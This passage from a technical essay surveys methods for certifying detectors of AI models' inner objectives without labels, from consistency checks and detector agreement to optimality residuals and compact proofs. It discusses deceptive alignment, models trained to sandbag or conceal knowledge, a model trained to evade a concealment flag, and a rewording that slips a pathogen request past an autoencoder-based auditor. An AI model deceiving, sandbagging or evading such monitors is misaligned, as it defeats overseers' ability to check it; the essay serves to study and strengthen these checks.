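The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues used labels in this part of the evaluation to score both readings and keep the more accurate one. They describe a way to choose between the readings without labels in principle, using statements joined by "and".

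A low loss would certify that the probe has found the model's knowledge only if few other features in a language model satisfy the same consistency conditions. Burns and colleagues argued that this is likely.

### Other features are consistent too

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the claim is false for this loss. Take any rule that sorts questions into two groups, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Let the probe output $p(x^+) = 1$ and $p(x^-) = 0$ for even questions, and the reverse for odd ones. For an even question the loss is

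$$\left[1 - (1 - 0)\right]^2 + \min(1, 0)^2 = 0$$

and it is also zero for an odd question. This probe gets a perfect score, although it only counts letters.

Their second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" for some question. Subtracting each number from one gives 0.1 and 0.8, which flips the probe's answer from yes to no. The first term of the loss stays at 0.01. The second term changes, but only because the original formula rewards outputs near 0 and not outputs near 1. With a corrected version that treats the two alike, the total loss stays the same. Since the answers to any chosen questions can be flipped this way, for any probe and any pattern of answers there is a probe with the same loss that gives that pattern.

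The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. In one, which tested whether film reviews could be classified as positive or negative, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50%. Two simpler unsupervised methods had learned to distinguish the added words. Contrast-consistent search gave different results depending on the probe's random starting values, and in many runs it identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

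Real datasets don't contain stray words like "banana", so a second experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and stated her randomly assigned opinion of each review. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, though the researchers point out that the probe might only detect whether Alice's opinion and the final answer match. A model trained to follow instructions showed a similar pattern only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

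In a third experiment, the prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and always answers wrongly when a text is about a company, but it never gave her opinion on the question being asked. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes then matched Alice's wrong answers about companies, though they were accurate on other topics. The simpler methods mostly classified the company texts correctly.

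A plausible explanation is that these methods find whatever stands out most. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), contrast-consistent search removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, the "Yes" or "No". It then assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge, though nothing in the loss enforces this.

Farquhar and colleagues expect that adding more consistency conditions would rule out the banana feature but not Alice's opinion, so the conditions would not isolate the model's knowledge. A capable language model probably represents the beliefs of many people and groups, because this helps it predict their writing, and each of those sets of beliefs can be consistent.

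I think the problem is at least as bad for objectives. A language model may represent the goals of its user, its developers and a character in a story, and each can be as coherent as its own. Deceptive alignment is the worst case, because a deceptive model has to represent roughly what training selects for. Its network then contains a second consistent objective besides its own, which is the one the developer hopes to find.

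### Consistent choices

Economists have studied consistency conditions for goals for decades, and *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes applying them to language models. It uses representation theorems, which state that a set of choices obeys certain rules if and only if some objective explains all of them. An auditor can therefore test whether a model's choices fit some objective of a given kind without knowing which one.

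Suppose a model has 10 dollars a week to spend on fruit. In the first week apples cost 1 dollar and bananas cost 2, and it buys 2 apples and 4 bananas. In the second week the prices are swapped, and it buys 4 apples and 2 bananas. The second basket would have cost only 8 dollars in the first week, so the model apparently preferred the first basket. But in the second week the first basket would also have cost only 8 dollars, and the model bought the second basket instead. If the model always prefers more fruit to less, no fixed preference explains both weeks.

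The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference forbids contradictions like this one, including those that run through a chain of several choices. To measure how badly a model violates it, an auditor can count a basket as affordable only if it costs less than some fraction of the budget, and lower this fraction until the contradiction disappears. In the fruit example this happens at 0.8. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues found an average fraction above 0.997 for GPT-3.5 in 2023, although their tests used only two goods and a limited number of budgets.

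Passing the test reveals very little about the model's goals. A model that spends everything on apples passes, and so does one that always splits its money equally. Andrews stresses that a coherent model could have terrible goals, and he presents the test as a complement to other evaluations. The fitted preference is also only a behavioural objective. Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role in each batch of questions, because there is no clear reason to expect consistent answers across roles. This is reasonable, but coherent choices might then reflect the role and not the model.

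Failing the test is more informative than passing it for someone checking a detector. If the model's choices contradict each other, no single preference of this kind can explain them all unless the model sometimes made mistakes. A detector that reports that the model follows one such preference perfectly must therefore be wrong.

### What incoherence can prove

A similar refutation works for probabilities. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, worked out how much miscalibration an auditor can prove from a predictor's answers alone. Miscalibration is the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies.

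Imagine a forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain every day and, when asked separately, an 80% chance of no rain. If it rains on a fraction $r$ of days, the average of the two errors is

$$\frac{|0.8 - r| + |0.8 - (1 - r)|}{2} \ge 0.3$$

whatever $r$ is. We don't need a single weather report to know that the forecaster is off by at least 0.3 on average. A bettor could exploit this by selling the forecaster both bets at 80 cents each. The bettor collects 1.60 dollars, pays out 1 dollar whatever the weather, and keeps 60 cents.

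Kato proves that, for any set of logically related questions whose answers take finitely many values, the smallest calibration error compatible with the answers equals the largest expected profit of a bettor who assumes the worst possible outcome each time. The kind of calibration error depends on what information the bettor may use. A bettor who must place the same bets every day gives the weakest lower bound on the error, and one who sees all the answers before betting gives the strongest, but for a stricter form of calibration.

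An audit that counts contradictions can overstate how badly calibrated the individual answers are. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster predicts rain perfectly but always gives "no rain" a 50% chance. The two probabilities never add up to one, but each is calibrated, since "no rain" does come true half of the time.

The exact bound for individual answers can also jump when the answers change only slightly. If the second forecaster's 50% becomes 50.1% on rainy days and 49.9% on dry ones, the provable error rises from 0 to just over 0.25. Rounding to whole percentages brings it back to 0. Kato gives a more stable bound by limiting how quickly the bettor's stakes can change as the answers change, but this bound can be far smaller than the exact one.

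Kato then tested four predictors on two datasets, one of news topics and one of encyclopedia topics, with the analysis fixed in advance. One combination of predictor and dataset failed a pilot criterion, and the other seven produced positive bounds, from 0.029 to 0.194. With the labels added afterwards, each bound was between about half and nine tenths of the estimated error. So the method proves a useful share of the error on real systems, at least on tasks with a short list of possible answers.

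The bounds that Kato calls certificates can show that a predictor is wrong by at least some amount, but not that it is right. Suppose a forecaster in a desert where it never rains announces an 80% chance of rain and a 20% chance of no rain every day. The two answers are coherent, so the bound is zero, yet each is off by 0.8. No other calculation from these answers alone could give a higher valid bound, because the same answers would be correct in a place where it rains on 80% of days. Kato therefore reads a bound of zero as "not refuted".

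The bounds have other limits:

- They don't show which answer is at fault. When "rain" and "no rain" both get 80%, either one could be correct.
- They depend on the auditor getting the logic right. If the auditor forgets a possible outcome, a calibrated predictor can receive a positive bound.
- A developer can remove the incoherence without removing the error. Adjusting the answers to the nearest coherent ones always brings the bound to zero, and Kato gives a case where this makes the calibration error of the individual answers *worse*.

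To apply this to an inner-objective detector, we could have it estimate three probabilities, that a model pursues the coin, the end wall, or anything else. If they add up to more than one, at least one is wrong. But the crude detector that reports the direction an agent moves would put 100% on "go right" for both coin agents and always pass this test.

The number of models needed could also be a problem. Kato's bounds first became positive after 170 to 1,580 independently drawn examples, and for a detector each example would be a whole model. Unlabelled models are easier to get than labelled ones, but hundreds of independently trained models would still be hard to get.

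### Agreement between detectors

If several detectors examine the same models, their disagreements show that at least some of them make mistakes. Under strong enough assumptions, the pattern of disagreement also shows how accurate each detector is. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published such a method for estimating doctors' error rates from their assessments of the same patients, without knowing the true answers.

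In a simple version, three detectors answer a yes-no question, such as whether a model pursues the coin. The truth is $y = +1$ for yes and $y = -1$ for no, and detector $i$'s verdict is $f_i = y e_i$. The factor $e_i$ is $+1$ when the detector is right, which happens with probability $p_i$, and $-1$ when it is wrong, so the average of $e_i$ is $p_i - (1 - p_i) = 2p_i - 1$.

Multiplying two verdicts makes the truth disappear, because $y^2 = 1$:

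$$f_i f_j = y^2 e_i e_j = e_i e_j$$

Now assume that the detectors make their errors independently, and that each is equally likely to err on a yes and on a no. Then the average of the product is the product of the averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[f_i f_j] = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$$

The left-hand side needs no labels. It is the share of models on which the two detectors agree minus the share on which they disagree, and it equals their correlation if "yes" and "no" verdicts are equally common. Suppose the values are 0.48 for detectors 1 and 2, 0.42 for 1 and 3, and 0.56 for 2 and 3. Three equations with three unknowns have a neat solution:

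$$(2p_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.42}{0.56} = 0.36$$

So $2p_1 - 1 = 0.6$, and detector 1 has an accuracy of 0.80. Dividing 0.48 and 0.42 by 0.6 gives 0.8 and 0.7 for the other two, or accuracies of 0.90 and 0.85. (The square root could also be $-0.6$, which would make all three detectors worse than chance. We have to assume that they aren't.)

This calculation gives an accuracy for each detector without any labels, but it doesn't certify that the detectors track the objective. Suppose all three instead track a correlate $c$, such as a trace that training on coins usually leaves behind, and $c$ matches the objective in 70% of models, independently of the detectors' errors. The verdicts are now $f_i = c e_i$, and since $c^2 = 1$ too, every correlation stays the same. The calculation still returns 0.80, 0.90 and 0.85, but these are now accuracies at detecting the correlate.

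A detector's verdict is correct if it reads the correlate correctly and the correlate matches the objective, or if it misreads the correlate and the correlate doesn't match. Its true accuracy is therefore

$$0.7\,p_i + 0.3\,(1 - p_i) = 0.3 + 0.4\,p_i$$

which gives 0.62, 0.66 and 0.64. More models would only measure the same correlations more precisely. If the correlate matched the objective in just half of the models, all three detectors would be no better than a coin toss, and the calculation would still rate them at 80% or more.

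Adding a better detector doesn't fix this. Suppose a fourth one reads the objective itself and is right about 90% of models, again with independent, symmetric errors. Its correlations with the other three are 0.4 times what they would have been if it had read the correlate equally well, which makes them 0.192, 0.256 and 0.224. The same formula then gives

$$(2p_4 - 1)^2 = \frac{0.192 \times 0.256}{0.48} = 0.1024$$

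or an inferred accuracy of 0.66.

| Detector | What it reads | Accuracy inferred from agreement | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correlate | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 2 | Correlate | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 3 | Correlate | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| 4 | Objective | 0.66 | 0.90 |

The only detector that measures the objective comes last. An auditor with four detectors can also check whether the six correlations between them fit the assumed formula, and here they fit perfectly. For example, multiplying the correlation between detectors 1 and 2 by the correlation between detectors 3 and 4 gives 0.1075, and so does multiplying the correlation between 1 and 3 by the correlation between 2 and 4. The check can't detect a correlate that takes the place of the truth throughout.

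Shared errors of this kind seem likely in practice. Farquhar and colleagues compared contrast-consistent search with a method that finds the direction along which activations vary most and ignores consistency. The two agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would have. Two independent methods that are each right 80% of the time, for example, should agree on 68% of questions (both right on 64%, both wrong on 4%). Without labels, those accuracies would be unknown, and the extra agreement would have looked like extra accuracy. Detectors of inner objectives would probably share even more errors, because researchers tend to develop them on the same few base models with similar fine-tuning.

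### Disagreement between copies

In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021), Yiding Jiang, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice with different random choices and measured how often the two copies disagreed on new, unlabelled images. The disagreement rate was close to the classifier's actual error rate.

They explained the match with an assumption about calibration. Imagine many copies of a classifier with two possible answers, and all the images on which 80% of the copies answer "cat". Two copies picked at random disagree on such an image with probability $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$. If the copies are calibrated as a group, 80% of these images show cats, so a random copy is wrong with probability $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8$, which is also 0.32. But if only half of the images show cats, a random copy's error rate is 0.5, while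 the disagreement rate is still 0.32.

Andreas Kirsch and Yarin Gal replied in 2022 that the assumption may make the theory impractical. In their reproduction, calibration could get worse as disagreement increased, which is when an error estimate matters most. An auditor also needs labels to check calibration on a new dataset, although the method was meant to make labels unnecessary.

A correlate breaks this assumption. If every copy of a detector reads the same correlate without error, the copies never disagree, so the estimated error rate is zero. But if the correlate matches the objective in only 70% of models, the true error rate is 30%. Training more copies on the same examples won't reveal these errors if they all learn to read the same correlate.

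### Flags for concealed answers

Another label-free approach compares what a model represents with what it outputs. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a police technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. The paper replaces the suspect with a language model and the crime details with the options of a multiple-choice question.

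The method first takes questions that the model can answer and averages the difference between its activations at the correct option and at the wrong ones. This gives a "recognition direction". For a new question, each option gets a score for how far its activations point in that direction. The concealment flag is

$$D = \max_j r_j - r_{\hat{y}}$$

where $r_j$ is the score of option $j$ and $\hat{y}$ is the option the model chose. If the model gives the answer it recognises, $D$ is zero. If it recognises one answer and gives another, $D$ is large.

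Dingeto tested whether the flag could separate wrong answers that hide knowledge from those that reflect ignorance. The flag reached an AUROC of 0.718 on a model trained to underperform, and 0.892 and 0.848 on two such models built by other researchers. A detector that used only the models' outputs scored 0.645, 0.845 and 0.860 on the same three. The flag did clearly better on the first model, slightly better on the second and slightly worse on the third, but combining the two signals worked best on both outside models. When Dingeto added the recognition direction at a wrong option, the main test model chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. This is decent evidence that the model uses the direction when it answers.

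The flag needs no correct answer for the question under test, but fitting the direction requires some questions with known answers. Ten were enough in one test. It also requires a checkpoint of the same model from before it was trained to conceal. The flag only works on models that haven't learned to evade it. When Dingeto trained a model to evade it, recognition fell to the level of questions the model didn't know, while the model kept its hidden abilities. Dingeto retracts an earlier version's claim that one form of the readout survived this attack.

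We could try the same method on objectives by listing several and asking the model which one it pursues, but the earlier checkpoint may no longer be a good guide. Training a model to hide the capital of France doesn't change the correct answer, so the old checkpoint is still a good guide to what the model knows. If the training gave the model a new objective, though, questions about its objective have different correct answers than they did at the old checkpoint. Like a lie detector, the method would also miss an objective that the model doesn't know it has.

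### Property tests for automated judges

An auditor who doesn't know the right score may still know how it should change. *Certifying the Judge* (ICML 2026) applies this idea to language models that grade theorems and specifications written in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs. A good judge should give a lower score after someone adds a bug or removes part of the specification, and roughly the same score when asked again or in different words. A computer can run these tests, along with a fourth that checks how the judge handles identical inputs.

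The researchers combined the four results into a trust index and compared it with human ratings for eight judges. The index ranked the judges much as people did, with rank correlations between 0.738 and 0.905 depending on the human labels used (1 would mean the same order). The best single predictor was whether the score dropped when part of the specification was missing. Stability was a weaker signal, which makes sense because a judge that gives everything the same score is perfectly stable.

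Eight judges is a small sample, and some were weak baselines or random controls, which are easy to rank below a decent judge. The method also isn't fully label-free, since it uses a small set of human ratings for calibration, and the paper claims no guarantee about judges in deployment. A judge could pass the bug and removal tests just by measuring how much a text differs from the original, without understanding either.

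These tests would still be useful for checking the language models that grade auditors' guesses in benchmarks such as AuditBench. They are harder to apply to a detector of inner objectives, because an auditor who retrains a model can't be sure how the retraining affected its objective, whereas deleting a line from a specification is known to make it worse.

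## Certificates from optimality and proof

Consistency checks compare a detector's answers with one another. An auditor can also compare a reported objective with what the model does next. If a detector reports that a model maximises $J$, then in new situations the model should choose an available option with the highest $J$. Anyone who can evaluate $J$ can check this without knowing the model's true objective.

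### Checking whether choices are optimal

Inverse optimisation is the study of how to recover an objective from observed decisions. A common method measures how far each decision is from being optimal. The top of a smooth hill is level, so in the simplest case one can look at the slope of $J$ at the chosen action $a$:

$$r = \lVert \nabla_a J(a) \rVert$$

This number is the *residual*, and it is zero if $a$ is the best action. When constraints keep the decision-maker from reaching the objective's maximum, the slope at the best action may not be zero. *Imputing a Convex Objective Function* (Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd, 2011) therefore offsets the slope with terms for the constraints in force and counts only what remains.

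Suppose a model sees a number $c$, the context, and picks a number $a$. A detector proposes that it maximises

$$J(a) = -(a-g)^2 - k(a-c)^2$$

The first term rewards actions near a fixed target $g$, and the second, weighted by $k$, rewards actions near $c$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best action, $a = (g + kc)/(1+k)$.

At $c = 0$ the model picks 2, which fits both $g = 2$ with $k = 0$ and $g = 4$ with $k = 1$, since $4/2 = 2$. At $c = 4$ the first pair gives 2 and the second gives 4. If the model picks 4, the residual is 4 for the first pair and 0 for the second, so the context $c = 4$ distinguishes them.

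Two contexts are just enough to work out two unknowns, so the third context is the first test. At $c = 10$ the surviving pair predicts 7. If the model picks 4 there, the residual is 12, and the auditor knows without any label that the detector's report is wrong about at least that context.

Passing is weaker evidence. Keshavarz and colleagues simulated a shopper who buys five products, and fitted a quadratic utility function to 200 purchases at different prices. The shopper's real utility function involved square roots, yet the fitted one predicted new purchases with a relative error of 6%. They also imitated a controller that plans several steps ahead with one that solves a smaller problem using a fitted function. Over 1,000 steps, the two controllers' average costs were 173.0 and 173.4. Such a fit helps to predict or replace a system, but it doesn't show what the system optimises, because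 a different objective did nearly as well.

Noise is also a problem in the original applications. *Imputing a variational inequality function or a convex objective function* (Bayen and Thai, 2018) shows that earlier methods need complete observations and aren't robust to measurement errors. Noise matters less here because an auditor can usually record a network's outputs exactly.

### Objectives and models that pass too easily

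A constant objective passes every optimality test. If $J(a) = 5$ for all actions, the slope is zero everywhere and every choice is optimal. A detector could therefore pass by reporting a constant objective for every model.

Nearly constant objectives are almost as bad as constant ones. Multiplying $J$ by 0.001 leaves the best action unchanged but turns a residual of 12 into 0.012, so a threshold on the residual is meaningful only once the scale of $J$ is fixed. Keshavarz and colleagues fix it using a part of the objective they already know, such as the price the shopper pays, but we don't know any part of a trained model's objective. *Data-driven inverse optimization with imperfect information* describes one alternative that doesn't depend on scale, which is to penalise the mismatch between predicted and actual choices. An auditor should also report how many of the available actions $J$ rules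 out, since a constant $J$ rules out none.

The slope is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum. If a detector gets the sign wrong and reports $-J$, the residual stays the same, even though $-J$ would mean that the model chooses the worst action every time. Keshavarz and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only convex cost functions, where any point with zero slope minimizes the cost. An auditor can't assume that a neural network's objective has this property. A language model's outputs are text, so there is usually no slope to measure, and the auditor has to score the chosen output against alternatives.

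A lookup table can pass the residual test even when $J$ is perfectly specified. Suppose an engineer computes $(4 + c)/2$ for every context from 0 to 1,000 and stores the answers in a table. The table passes the test in all of those contexts with $g = 4$ and $k = 1$, but it contains no target and doesn't search for anything, because the engineer did the optimisation when filling it in. The residual therefore tests for a behavioural objective and can't establish whether the model has an inner one.

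### An optimiser inside a transformer

The most favourable case for this kind of certificate is a network whose internal optimisation we can write down. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues described such networks in *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers* (2023). They trained transformers to predict the next item in synthetic sequences, each generated by its own hidden rule. The networks apparently learned to fit the rule while reading the sequence, using steps that resemble gradient descent on the prediction error so far.

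A small example shows how a transformer could do this. Suppose it has seen the pairs $(x, y) = (1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, and must predict $y$ for $x = 3$. It could look for a number $w$ such that $y = wx$, by minimising

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2$$

One step of gradient descent from $w = 0$, with step size $\eta$, gives $w = \eta \sum_i x_i y_i = 10\eta$. The prediction for a new input $x_q$ is then

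$$w x_q = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i x_q)$$

A simple attention layer can compute this sum by comparing the new input with each earlier one and adding up the earlier answers, weighted by the comparison. With $\eta = 0.2$, the step gives exactly $w = 2$, the network predicts 6, and the residual of $L$ is zero.

With $\eta = 0.1$, however, the step stops halfway, at $w = 1$. The network predicts 3 and the residual is 5, so the test rejects a network that does the same computation on the same objective. An optimality certificate can therefore reject a real optimiser that hasn't reached the optimum. It is also debatable whether one gradient step counts as a search in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, since the same formula describes a weighted sum.

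The mechanism is well supported for small transformers on synthetic tasks, but less so for language models trained on natural text. Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi compared learning from examples in the prompt with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, and found that the two changed the model's outputs in different ways.

Another line of work builds an optimiser into the network. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a layer that uses a standard numerical solver to minimise an in-context loss to optimality at every position. In tests with up to about a billion parameters, language models using this layer predicted text better than earlier recurrent networks but needed more computation to run. For such a layer, a residual near zero is a meaningful certificate that the solver works. But engineers chose the layer's objective, so there is no unknown objective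 to detect, and a network built from many of these layers could still use their predictions to pursue a different one.

### Proofs that cover every input

The residual test covers only the contexts somebody tries. A proof can cover all of them. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 tiny transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters. The theorems have the form

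$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(\text{correct answer}, M(x))\right] \ge b$$

where $f$ scores the output of model $M$ on input $x$. The method allows any score with a formal definition, and the researchers used accuracy. Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation on the weights never exceeds the true score, whichever network of this type one puts in. The second is a record of that calculation for the network in question.

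There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so the simplest proof runs the network on all of them. This takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations and certifies the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average. To shorten the proof, the researchers studied how the networks work. The attention head focuses mainly on large numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to. They also showed that a network gets a sequence right if it gets certain simpler sequences right, each with at most three distinct numbers. Checking only those takes about $2^{25}$ operations, about four million times fewer, and certifies 95.31%. An even shorter proof, with $2^{21}$ operations, certifies 70.2%.

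The certified accuracy drops because a proof has to cover the worst case for every part of the network that it doesn't describe. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents this as a way to grade explanations. A program takes the network and an explanation of it, and returns a worst-case bound. A poor explanation makes the bound looser but not false, so only the small program that checks the proof needs to be trustworthy.

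Worst-case assumptions become very expensive in deeper networks. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate the proofs with a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations in many layers with a single set of features. If $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ bounds the description's error at one layer, the bound at the next is

$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \text{new error}$$

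where $K_l$ is the most that layer $l$ can magnify a discrepancy. If every layer can double the error and adds 0.1 of its own, the bound after ten layers is 102.3, even if the actual error stays tiny. For a 33-million-parameter model that writes short stories, the method gives useful bounds within single layers but none for the whole model. Part of the error comes from features interacting at the same neuron. A training penalty raised the dominant feature's average share at a neuron from 30% to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in the description, so there is room for improvement.

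Other proofs concern the tools used to interpret a network. A sparse autoencoder, like the one in the reward-model auditing game, approximates part of the model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that small rewordings can change which features it displays. In their example, paraphrasing a request about growing a pathogen culture changes the displayed features to ones about workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on them would let the request through.

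Ladner and Althoff point out that a stand-in whose features never change would get a perfect stability score, whatever the model did. This is another form of the constant objective. They therefore also bound how far the stand-in's output can differ from the model's activations when synonyms replace the words of a sentence. Retraining a GPT-2 autoencoder with verification in mind shrank this bound by about 90%, but only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features provably survived the rewordings. The autoencoder may not be the cause, since GPT-2 itself changed its next-word prediction for 21% of single-synonym replacements. The proofs also treat each layer separately, because current verifiers can't handle the whole model.

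### Estimates without samples

A bound that must hold in the worst case may be too much to ask. The Alignment Research Center, a research organisation that works on the theory of alignment, instead looks for estimates that are accurate on average. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes the quantity it most wants to estimate:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[C(M(x))\right]$$

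Here $D$ is a distribution of inputs, and $C$ is a "catastrophe detector" that returns 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The expectation is the probability of a catastrophe. Random testing is impractical if that probability is very small. But suppose we analyze the network and find that a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. We could then estimate the three probabilities with about three million samples and multiply them to get $10^{-18}$. Observing such a catastrophe directly would take around $10^{18}$ samples.

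The Center calls an estimate *mechanistic* if it follows from the network's structure and doesn't assume that unseen cases resemble seen ones. For example, we can calculate a neuron's average output without running it. Suppose the neuron adds 3 times one input to 4 times another and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the sum has a standard deviation of 5, so the average output is $5/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 1.99.

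*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this calculation through whole networks. At each layer, the method keeps an approximate description of the distribution of activations, including its averages, correlations and sometimes finer details. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, its estimates were in some cases over 100 times more efficient than sampling. They were especially good for rare events. With about the computation needed for 5,695 samples, one version estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. That many random samples would almost certainly include no such event.

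These networks were untrained, though, with random weights. The method has good guarantees only for random networks, and the error guarantee covers only the average over them, so the error on a particular network could still be large. A trained network contains structure that the estimator must take into account. The Center plans to supply this structure as an "explanation", which may be as large as the network and unreadable to people.

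An explanation could pass a test on a single question by stating the answer, so the Alignment Research Center requires the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the network. The residual test similarly uses fresh contexts because a detector could otherwise fit its report to the choices it had seen.

Finding the explanation may also require access to training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026), one researcher's account of the Center's programme, explains why. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code tells you nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. If a model's workings could be hidden in its weights like that, analysing the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case. The plan is therefore to record structure as training adds it, which an auditor who receives only the finished weights couldn't do.

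### Better alternatives as evidence

Proving that something isn't optimal is much easier than proving that it is, because one better alternative is enough. *Training Under Challenge* (Yeganegi, Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) uses this to certify at least how far a trained network is from the lowest loss its architecture could reach on fixed data. Suppose the network has a loss of 0.50, and refitting its last layer while leaving the rest alone brings the loss down to 0.42. The original network was then at least 0.08 above the minimum. The improved network is what the paper calls an *executable* certificate, and anyone can rerun it to check the result.

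If no challenger does better, we know only that those challengers failed. Yeganegi and colleagues construct a case in which training reaches a perfectly fitted last layer infinitely many times and still converges to a suboptimal network. To turn a pass into an upper bound on the gap between the network and the optimum, we have to show that the challenges cover every direction in which the network could improve. In a test on the image network ResNet-18, where the optimum was known, eight challenges covered all 240 output directions under audit, and the resulting bounds were within factors of 1.74 to 3.02 of the true gap.

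This approach could be adapted to a detector's verdict. If the detector reports that a model maximises $J$, the auditor looks for another policy that the same network could carry out and that scores higher on $J$. Armstrong and colleagues' two CoinRun agents are a rough example. The standard agent got the coin 59.13% of the time and the improved one 71.70%, so the standard agent is at least about 12.6 percentage points below the best possible score, subject to sampling error. This refutes the claim that the standard agent collects coins as well as possible, but it doesn't rule out that the agent tries to and is bad at it.

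### Scoring well on an objective and pursuing it

The methods measure different things, and researchers have tried them on very different systems:

| Method | What it certifies or estimates | Where researchers tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality residual | Distance of observed choices from optimal ones, for a named objective | Simulated shoppers and controllers |
| Compact proof | Lower bound on accuracy | One-layer transformers with about 8,300 parameters |
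| Proof from a crosscoder | Bound on error within a single layer | A 33-million-parameter language model |
| Verified stand-in | Largest difference between a model's activations and a readable substitute | GPT-2 and other language models, layer by layer |
| Mechanistic estimate | Average output over random inputs | Untrained networks up to 256 neurons wide |
| Executable certificate | Distance from the lowest possible training loss | Networks including ResNet-18 |

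Suppose somebody extended compact proofs to CoinRun and proved that an agent gets the coin on at least 99% of ordinary levels. That theorem could hold for both the coin-seeking agent and the one that runs right, and so could a certificate that training had reached the best possible score.

Adding levels with moved coins would separate the two agents. A proof has an advantage over testing because it covers every level in the distribution, including those with a rare trigger. A model that recognises tests can't invalidate the proof, provided the distribution also includes the inputs the model will meet in deployment. Nobody can write down that distribution for a language model. Even if someone proved that a model's choices are optimal for $J$ on every input, the proof would describe only its behavioural objective.

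Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seem to require more understanding of a model's mechanism. An arbitrary lookup table has no mechanism to exploit, so a proof about it has to check its entries one by one. A short proof of optimality would therefore be evidence against a table, but not evidence of a goal. The networks that find the largest of four numbers have short proofs, which are based on an explanation in which a head attends to large numbers and copies them, without searching over possible answers.

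For some purposes the inner objective doesn't matter. A reliable estimate of how often a model causes a catastrophe would apply whether the model is deceptive or clumsy, so long as the catastrophe detector recognises the catastrophes. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could fool it. Winer describes another tool, mechanistic anomaly detection, that would show whether a model's outputs look good for the right reasons, which is close to what a certificate for inner objectives would need. According to Winer, nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and as of June 2026 work on it had mostly been set aside for later.

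## Telling a certificate that tracks from one that correlates

A certificate might respond to a correlate of the objective it is meant to certify, a property that usually accompanies the objective in the models researchers have tested. Agreement between detectors doesn't expose this error, since three detectors that read the same correlate looked accurate when compared with one another. To find out what a certificate responds to, we need models that have either the objective or the correlate, but not both.

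### Two tests for tracking

A certificate *tracks* an objective if it passes two tests:

1. Change the objective and hold the correlate fixed. The result should change.
2. Change the correlate and hold the objective fixed. The result should stay the same.

Write $K(o, c)$ for the certificate's result on a model with objective $o$ and correlate $c$. For two objectives A and B, and a correlate that is either present (1) or absent (0), tracking means

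$$K(A, c) \ne K(B, c) \quad \text{and} \quad K(o, 1) = K(o, 0)$$

for both values of $c$ and both objectives. Neither test is enough alone. A certificate that approves every model passes the second, and one whose result changes whenever anything about the model changes passes the first.

Suppose we have 200 models, of which 100 pursue A and 100 pursue B. Training on A usually leaves some trace in the network, and training on B usually doesn't:

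| | Trace present | Trace absent |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues A | 90 | 10 |
| Pursues B | 10 | 90 |

Suppose a certificate approves the verdict "this model pursues A" if and only if the model has the trace. It is right about 90 of the 100 models that pursue A and 90 of the 100 that pursue B, so it scores 90%. Researchers then build a new set with 50 models for each of the four combinations of objective (A or B) and trace (present or absent). The certificate is right about only the 50 A models with the trace and the 50 B models without it, so its score drops to 50%, the same as chance.

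A certificate that measures the objective itself, but inaccurately, and is right for 80% of the models in every combination would score 80% on both sets. Anyone who compared it with the previous certificate only on the first set would pick the wrong one.

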